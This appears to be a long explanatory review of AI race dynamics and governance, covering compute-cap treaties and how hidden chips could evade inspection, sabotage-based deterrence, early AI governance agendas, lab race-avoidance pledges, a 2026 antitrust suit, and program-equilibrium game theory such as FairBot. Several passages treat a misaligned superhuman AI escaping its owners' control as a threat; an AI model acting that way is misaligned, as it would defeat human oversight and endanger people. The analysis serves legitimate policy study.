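A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the ban slightly below the amount of computation used to train models near the leading edge in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

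So that these limits could be enforced, members would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running at a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors could watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use, and rerun some of their work to check whether the owners had described it truthfully.

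Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. One such run would probably not be dangerous with the methods of 2025, because the limit includes a safety margin, but that margin shrinks as methods improve.

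Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. Some improvements also arrive suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by itself. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

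For this reason the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Governments can't count ideas as they can count chips, so they would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. This is the kind of surveillance of scientists that seemed so intrusive in 2011, though it would be narrower, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The chip rules solve much of the problem of monitoring computers, but only while the far less certain controls on research hold.

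The draft also leaves existing AI chips in use, so that people can keep benefiting from current models. A country that openly left the treaty would therefore already have the hardware for a new project. If members instead destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, giving others much longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive rule because they thought it politically easier, but they acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

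Nuclear history offers some help with the details. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies problems that both fields share, such as protecting sensitive information and checking a whole country's stock of dual-use items. It also found that states were probably less willing to pay for verification of AI because they gave AI security a lower priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by a co-author of the draft treaty, points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI. Governments would have to bind those companies by domestic law, as the United States did with its chemical industry after it joined the ban on chemical weapons.

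### How reliable verification has to be

A treaty can work with less reliable inspections if its members have little desire to cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this would be true of a treaty on superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as those who favor racing usually assume, the paper argues that a race would be disastrous even for the country in front. Its rivals might attack before it finished, or it might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

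A state that accepts this reasoning prefers restraint if its rival also holds back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both sides hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, if the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text.)

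If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so inspections need only make a state about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. This threshold depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be 50% confident. If it were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however confident the state was.

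Much therefore depends on how leaders judge the danger of winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, but Shulman and Armstrong had warned that the powers most optimistic about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence may see a prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees a trust dilemma, and a treaty has to restrain both. Katzke and Futerman think fear of conflict may be enough to enforce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more cautious, arguing that verification only provides information, and that the enforcement needed to deter defection would have to be very strong where a decisive strategic advantage is at stake.

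A state may also refuse inspections that would expose military secrets along with any cheating. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of society. AI in general meets neither condition. A project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. This partly answers the dual-use objection of 2011, but only while training remains that large and centralised.

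Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* how much verification a treaty would need if countries can gain by cheating. In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If the rival detects the advance in time, it resumes its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which falls below the 2.5 from mutual restraint once q exceeds about 32%.

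Detection must come before the cheater catches up. Gan assumes that the weaker country starts six months behind. If the leader pauses and the weaker country secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time a cheater needs falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

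Inspectors then have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection, which raises the cost of monitoring. If they make an average of m discoveries a month, their chance of catching a cheater within w months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. A 32% chance requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. Each gains 1.5 from avoiding a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The required rate passes this limit when w falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

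These dates are only illustrations, since Gan chose the payoffs without evidence. In the example, catching up also counts as a decisive victory, although in the same model the original leader could restart on schedule after a 36-month pause and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A more robust conclusion is that a pause that is safe in its first year may not be safe in its third if chips keep accumulating. The draft treaty allows for this by letting its council cap yearly AI chip production.

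A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. To reduce that chance to 10%, governments would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, according to Gan's formula. That is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

Gan's example would become a trust dilemma if the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone were above 34%, rather than 20%, and everything else stayed the same. A secret advance would then be worth less than mutual restraint, even if it succeeded. In that case, persuading governments that their own projects are dangerous could help a treaty more than better inspections would.

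### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another without a treaty. Under their scheme, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by military force. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage it if it made such a bid. The attack would come before the project succeeded, which addresses the problem that a violator might escape later punishment.

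It also relies on the threat of attacks on a leading AI project. Katzke and Futerman list such attacks among the main reasons not to race, because they could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten them anyway, and want to keep the escalation under control. They recommend better communication between the rivals, and data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

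The most serious practical objection comes from the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), who argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough to know when to strike. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost far less than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said it surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to react, or from one of many scattered laboratories. And spies who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its discoveries, which would speed up the race.

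A state that missed a breakthrough could lose everything, and one that mistook a new cloud computing service for a superintelligence project could start a war. Under a treaty, states can first inspect a suspicious data centre, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, whereas under a system of sabotage their first response may be an attack.

Arnold still regards the scheme as a useful starting point, and inspections could supply some of the information it lacks. The draft treaty would give its members a register of every large group of chips. Scher and colleagues note that chips gathered in known places are easier both to watch and to strike. That would strengthen deterrence, but it could also discourage governments that expect sabotage from declaring their chips honestly, because the register would show their rivals where to strike.

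## AI governance agendas and promises between laboratories

Race models and treaty proposals each dealt with part of the problem of competing developers. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers around Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to organise the whole problem into a field called AI governance, which studies the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. In those years, developers and researchers also began making public promises about how they would compete.

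### How the field began

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had chapters on multipolar scenarios and on strategy, and funding to study such questions soon followed. Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016) lists a recommended grant of $1.5 million from the non-profit Future of Life Institute for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on long-term AI policy. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" at a 2017 effective altruism conference. He finished the first draft of a research agenda that July.

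Arms races were a prominent concern from the start. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the abstract of a talk by Dafoe, singles out an international arms race as the conflict that students of AI politics should learn to overcome. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described a new Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, with almost a dozen people. The centre's annual report for 2018 still described its field as in its infancy.

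### Dafoe's agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) mostly poses questions for others to answer. He imagines a leading laboratory that expects to develop superhuman abilities in strategic fields, such as hacking, persuasion or AI research, within 6 to 24 months. The field's task is to work out beforehand what laboratories, governments and the public should do in that situation.

The agenda has three clusters of questions, which Dafoe compares to parts of the work of building a city:

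- The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how fast it might improve and how much safety would cost. A city planner would similarly need to know the price and strength of steel.
- AI politics covers how firms, governments, researchers and the public compete and cooperate, as a city's developers, residents and businesses do.
- Ideal governance covers the institutions that people would build if they could cooperate well enough, which correspond to the city's master plan. Dafoe called this the least developed cluster.

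Answers in one cluster affect the others. If safety adds only 1–10% to the cost of an advanced system, competing developers might pay for it without much outside pressure. If it more than doubles the cost, ensuring safety might require drastic new institutions. Dafoe also asked whether engineers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities. If they could, inspectors might be able to check the objectives of a rival's AI without learning the technical secrets behind its capabilities.

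He asked whether a smaller lead always makes the leader in a race more reckless, as the 2013 model predicts when capabilities are public. He thought this plausible but cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. If close races are worse, a leading developer arguably ought to stop its discoveries from spreading, although sharing them is one way rivals build trust.

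Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Lasting totalitarianism, if surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons let rulers do without the consent of the public or the army.
- War between great powers, if AI gives one of them a first-strike advantage, shifts power quickly, or speeds up a crisis beyond human control.
- Superhuman AI systems whose goals do not fully match human values.
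- Erosion of values through competition, if everyone must repeatedly sacrifice what they care about in order to keep up.

Two of the four risks, war and the erosion of values, arise from competition. The mismatch of goals is the only one that originates inside an AI system, but Dafoe thought that racing would probably make it much more likely, because safety work takes time and money. Totalitarianism arises from conflict between rulers and the ruled, and could happen in a country with no foreign rivals.

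Dafoe also distinguished accident risks, which come from a particular AI system, from systemic risks, which emerge among many competing and cooperating agents. For example, AI might make accidental nuclear war more likely by changing the military balance before governments have developed new norms to manage it, even if no single system malfunctions. Dafoe called this way of thinking "relatively neglected". His remark supports the charge of neglect as a description of the field up to 2018, but it also shows that a leading research group had noticed the gap and was recruiting people to fill it. Because the agents in his politics cluster are mainly human institutions, the agenda is more useful for studying rival owners of AI than interactions between the AI systems themselves.

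### Six conditions for cooperation

Dafoe conjectured that international cooperation on AI would be more likely under six conditions, and judged how well AI meets them compared with other fields:

| Condition | Dafoe's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Could be favourable, if they come to see racing as a threat to human existence and cooperation as hugely beneficial |
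| 2. They otherwise trust each other | Favourable, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races |
| 3. They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| 4. Compliance is easy to verify, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| 5. A party loses little if the other cheats, for instance because cheating takes a long time to pay off | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
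| 6. Other incentives to cheat are weak | Unfavourable |

Three of these conditions correspond to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the interest in an agreement is the difference between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The loss from being cheated is the drop from 2 to 0, and the incentive to cheat is the rise from 2 to 3. The other three conditions concern whether the players trust each other, agree on what counts as defection, and can detect it.

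The two conditions that Dafoe thought might favour AI depend on beliefs and political relations, which can improve or worsen quickly. In his agenda, he wrote that resentment over technology was arguably the motive for the trade war that the United States had begun with China. The four unfavourable conditions depend more on the technology. Verification has since become somewhat easier, because inspectors can count specialised chips. Dafoe did not test his conjectures against past negotiations, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

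### From a standards agency to a single developer

Norms, agreements, treaties and permanent institutions are increasingly formal ways to avoid a race. A norm can arise without anyone signing anything, but tends to be crude. International cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and ends with institutions. Dafoe described four models for an institution, each with more power than the one before:

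- A safety agency would set standards. He thought this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because countries can't comply with an agreement until they know what compliance is.
- A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also check compliance, rule on violations, and then authorise states to impose sanctions.
- An enforcement body would have enough power of its own to make states comply.
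- A development authority would control the dangerous technology itself. It would run a global AI programme, largely outside the control of the great powers, with a monopoly on AI of military importance.

The development authority takes its name from failed American plans of 1946 for an international agency to control atomic energy. It resembles the United Nations project that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed in the same year as Dafoe's agenda. A more powerful institution would make cheating harder, but it would do more harm if someone corrupted or captured it. Dafoe therefore asked how to build a government that cannot become totalitarian, and whether great powers would ever give up enough control to create one. He left open whether cooperation in a multipolar world could provide enough security, and also raised the possibility of a winning coalition or a dominant world power.

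### What a governance scheme should provide

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018, first version 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn set out criteria for judging any such scheme. To avoid choosing one political philosophy, they ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who already disagree. Someone who now gives a goal such as economic equality a weight of X should give it a weight of f(X) in the new circumstances. The function f might add a fixed amount, so that people with different starting points all move in the same direction. They call the result a vector field, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

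Their arrows point towards twelve goals, under four headings:

| Heading | Goals |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress; safe AI; drastic stabilising measures if a failure of coordination would otherwise bring catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; a wide range of values satisfied wherever that takes only a tiny fraction of total resources; no needless upheaval in wealth and power |
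| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinated limits on creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; quick and decisive action; rules that can adapt |

Several of these goals concern competition. Bostrom and his co-authors listed three ways a failure to coordinate could be catastrophic. Somebody might use AI to invent a cheap weapon capable of destroying humanity, developers might race and neglect safety, or countries might lower their standards to attract business. For example, a country that protected digital workers from exploitation could lose its industry to one that did not.

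The goals for sharing benefits could make a race less hostile. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most people should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on winning. Sharing would also become very cheap. A basic income of $40,000 for every person would take 5% of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. At that level of wealth, whether the winner gives away 1% or 10% matters less than whether it gives anything at all. In the 2013 race model, a credible promise to share would reduce enmity, because losing would no longer be a disaster. But the winner would have to keep the promise after winning, and the paper leaves the question of how to ensure this to later research.

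Digital minds could create another danger, one of the clearest examples in the early governance literature of a problem among many AI systems that making each one safe would not solve. If digital minds had votes and could copy themselves, rival groups could win elections by making more copies. A democracy would have to deny some of them equal votes, restrict copying, or accept that political power goes to whoever is willing and able to pay for the most copies.

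The goal of stabilisation is harder to reconcile with a multipolar world. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that stabilisation might require an option to create a singleton, intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. They also suggested strengthening existing international institutions. Another of their goals, acting faster than treaty negotiations normally allow, would be easier for a central authority than for many governments that must all agree.

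### Sharing research

In 2015, several technology entrepreneurs and researchers founded the AI laboratory OpenAI, partly on the principle that sharing AI widely would stop a small group from monopolising it. Bostrom examined this idea in his 2017 paper on openness. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights.

If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders lose much of their advantage, and more teams come close to the frontier. Bostrom gave the example of safety work that takes six months and can't start until the rest of the system is complete. Only a leader more than six months ahead could do that work and still finish first. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system run a hundred times slower. Having more teams near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one is willing to go ahead without safeguards,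 and harder for all of them to agree not to.

Openness makes it less likely that one developer captures all the benefits. Whether it helps large organisations or small ones depends on what limits AI progress. If computing power is the main limit, openness favours those who can afford the most of it, but if only one idea is missing, a small group may find it.

Bostrom illustrated the second case with a deliberately simple model. Each researcher finds any particular idea at rate r, so a lone researcher finds it within y years with probability p = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ, and finds all k ideas needed for advanced AI with probability pᵏ. A group of n researchers who pool their ideas finds each idea in that time with probability q = 1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ, and all k with probability qᵏ.

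If ry is 0.1, for example, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding one idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance, about 6.6 times as high. If a project needs three ideas and nobody publishes, the chances fall to about 0.09% and 25%, which makes the group nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. Publishing two of the three ideas would therefore remove most of the group's relative advantage.

Bostrom also did not expect safety to follow from having many AI systems of similar strength. Systems that share code may share the same flaw, and different systems can interact in unexpected ways, as trading programs did in the American stock market crash of May 2010. Even a stable balance among AI systems might not protect people, just as competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them.

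His recommendations depend on what developers share. Publishing safety techniques is good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and openness about a project's goals and governance can build trust. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify a race. Publishing code and algorithms probably does little harm while advanced AI is far away, because the information would spread anyway. A laboratory that plans to stop publishing when the stakes rise makes its early openness safer, but it gives rivals less assurance because it hasn't committed itself to sharing.

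Bostrom suggested other ways to align rivals' interests, including owning stock in one another, joint research and pledges to collaborate. A neutral organisation could monitor the projects' progress, help them coordinate at critical moments and settle disputes. By the time his paper came out, researchers had begun to write pledges, though without a neutral monitor.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference the institute held that year. The fifth of the 23 principles, on avoiding a race, is that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another is that developers should create superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, rather than for one state or organisation. The principles have 5,720 signatories, at least 1,200 of them AI and robotics researchers.

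The principle on racing does not specify which standards teams should follow, who should check, or what should happen to a team that breaks its promise. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers whether the principle could work. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought it would be difficult to enforce except by getting people to accept it. The philosopher Patrick Lin wanted to develop a shared culture first, but thought the AI community lacked cohesion because its members came from so many fields. Conn also asked how teams could review one another's safety work without revealing trade secrets.

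The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that one will get a disproportionate share of the benefits. This links the two principles, because a winner that had to share everything would gain little by neglecting safety. Greene's argument does not cover a developer that races because it thinks its rivals are careless or expects them to break the promise to share.

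### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

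In the 2013 race model, merging teams is one of the most effective ways to reduce risk, and this clause of OpenAI's Charter is in effect an advance offer to merge. Rivals who believed it would have less reason to fear OpenAI and a stronger incentive to show that their own work was safe. In the Charter, OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research over time while sharing more of its safety research, which is close to what Bostrom had advised.

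However, the clause was a weak commitment. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and had more than a 50% chance of success. Forecasts of AI progress vary so much that a rival could put its own chance at 60% while OpenAI put it at 45%, and no outside judge would settle the disagreement. The threshold also works badly when there are several rivals. If three careful rivals each had an independent 40% chance of success within two years, none would reach the threshold, even though the chance that at least one would succeed was 78%.

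The words "typical" and "might" in the clause allowed OpenAI to choose another trigger, and OpenAI would still have to negotiate the promised agreements when the commercial stakes were highest. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so OpenAI remained in the competition that the clause was meant to end.

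OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as evidence of its good incentives. In April 2026 it published new principles without the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that month that AGI had a "ring of power" effect that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. His argument repeats OpenAI's original reasoning about openness and has the same difficulty Bostrom had identified, that wider access can leave developers with less time for safety. Only OpenAI could have applied the clause, and it was also free to drop it, so the clause was not binding in practice.

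### Agreement and antitrust in 2026

Leaders of the largest AI companies came closer to a joint promise in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress and strengthening safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

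Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to make less progress than competition would have produced, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global slowdown.

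The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to private agreements among rivals. Public statements of support do not by themselves prove an agreement, and the case may depend on whether the companies made definite commitments. But the threat of a lawsuit can make companies avoid safety talks even if they would eventually win in court.

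The suit shows a problem with the race-avoidance principle. Precautions take time, so companies that agree to be more careful are also agreeing to go more slowly. A company might defend common testing standards more easily than a common pace, but if the tests take months, they affect customers similarly. A company acting alone can legally slow down, but it has the strongest competitive reason not to.

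Amodei had foreseen that antitrust law might prevent talks between laboratories. He asked the government to mediate the talks, or at least make them possible, and sought a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. A waiver would make the talks lawful, but it would not provide the outside checking that the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter lacked.

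## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

The OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar principles relied on promises that outsiders could not check. Programs might be able to make promises that others can check, because a program's source code determines what it will do, and another program can read that code before acting.

In the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player's choice can depend on the other's, so a player loses nothing by defecting. Game theorists change this by having each player submit a program that receives the other program's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A player who submits an uncooperative program may now lose the other side's cooperation, even in a single game.

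A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that can read each other's code, where neither owner gains by submitting a different one. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, but the programs' moves need not be an equilibrium of the original game, so mutual cooperation becomes possible.

### Exact copies

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a simple program that compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two match exactly, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot.

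With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one owner switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that owner gets at most 1 point, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch points out that if one programmer adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores), the codes no longer match, so both programs defect and each owner's payoff falls from 2 to 1. An extra space or a different programming language would have the same effect. Owners could agree on the exact text in advance, but the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld noted in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that this is very difficult when people write complicated programs independently, perhaps years apart.

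Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any average payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, each player must get at least 1 point.

For example, both owners could submit a program under which player 2 always cooperates, player 1 cooperates 60% of the time, and both defect if the codes differ. Player 1 then averages 2.4 points and player 2 averages 1.2, but player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the owners still have to bargain over its terms.

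### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A less fragile program would respond to what its opponent does instead of how its code looks. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, but if both programs do this, each run starts a run of the other program, and neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoided this regress by using proofs. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

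When FairBot plays against itself, the two copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. This outcome is hard to guess because each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both proof searches should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

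Write □P for "there is a proof of P". The theorem is:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem shows that the axioms can prove this formula only when they can also prove P itself.

The argument for FairBot is then short:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. So □P → P.
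3. Step 2 follows directly from FairBot's code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves P. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first found this argument and described it in an unpublished draft. The argument relies on the two programs being the same, so Barasz and his co-authors also gave a version for two FairBots written by different people. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first.

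1. The first program cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

This version does not depend on how the programmers wrote the code. The programs can be in different languages and even use different axioms, as long as the two sets of axioms share enough logic to carry out the argument.

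Critch argues that FairBot is right to cooperate once it has found its proof, even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves simultaneously. Printing "defect" at that point could no longer influence the other computer, and would seem to earn 3 points instead of 2. Critch answers that no program can get this outcome, because one that defected at that point would have different code, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates.

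### Defecting against a program that always cooperates

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone regardless of their code. This earns FairBot 2 points where defection would have earned 3. PrudentBot, also from the 2014 paper, corrects this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

- a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
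- a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests.

The second proof needs an extra axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule this out. Without the extra axiom, neither of two PrudentBots could prove that the other defects against DefectBot, and they would fail to cooperate.

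The table gives the payoff to the program in each row:

| | Exact copy of itself | Rewritten copy of itself | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though doing so may seem unkind. A person with a cold can stay home or go out and spread it, and the virus could mutate into something worse but almost never does. This can be modeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to return the virus's cooperation by infecting their friends.

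The case for exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, is weaker when a strategic opponent has written the program. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld described an opponent who picks a program at random from a list. The first program is CooperateBot, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that exploits CooperateBot may lose more against the rest of the list than it gains.

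PrudentBot is not the best possible program, and there may not be one, because for any program X somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and his co-authors also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against PrudentBot, which is too cautious to cooperate with DefectBot. They found no satisfactory definition of "optimal", even among programs whose behaviour depends only on what they can prove about others' actions. An owner choosing a program therefore has to judge which opponents it is likely to meet.

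### Proof searches that end

The 2014 paper defines FairBot as a program that searches proofs of every length. A real computer can't do that, because the search never ends when no proof exists. Critch showed in 2016 that the result still holds when the search has a limit. His bounded FairBot checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates.

If k is very small, no useful proof fits and two bounded FairBots defect. To show that they cooperate when k is large, Critch proved a new version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙ P mean that P has a proof of at most n characters. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters would make p(k) true. Then there is some threshold beyond which the axioms prove p(k) for every k:

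If ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some K, ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

The symbol ⊢ means "the axioms prove". The limit f(k) must also grow fast enough for the argument to fit within it. With an efficient proof system, any f that eventually outgrows every multiple of the logarithm of k is fast enough. For two bounded FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k.

Critch then extended the result to programs of different designs. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, at most k + G(L) characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. L is the length of the opponent's code, and G is an increasing function that allows longer proofs about longer programs. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair designs cooperate with each other once both of their values of k are above some threshold, even if those values differ.

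This result is strong because two designers need only follow the same principle of fairness, without sharing any code. But the threshold depends on the pair of designs, and the theorem does not give its size, so a designer who knows nothing about the opponent cannot be certain that a given limit is high enough.

The search could also be extremely slow. If the program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, using 50 possible characters, each extra character allowed in a proof multiplies the number of candidates by 50. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, replied that the theorem holds whatever order the program searches in. If both programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This helps most when the designers know roughly what kind of opponent to expect. The three researchers thought that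 a practical version could run on an ordinary computer, but listed building one as an open problem.

### Simulating the opponent

Simply running the opponent's program fails only because the chain of simulations never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a simple program that avoids this. With some small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

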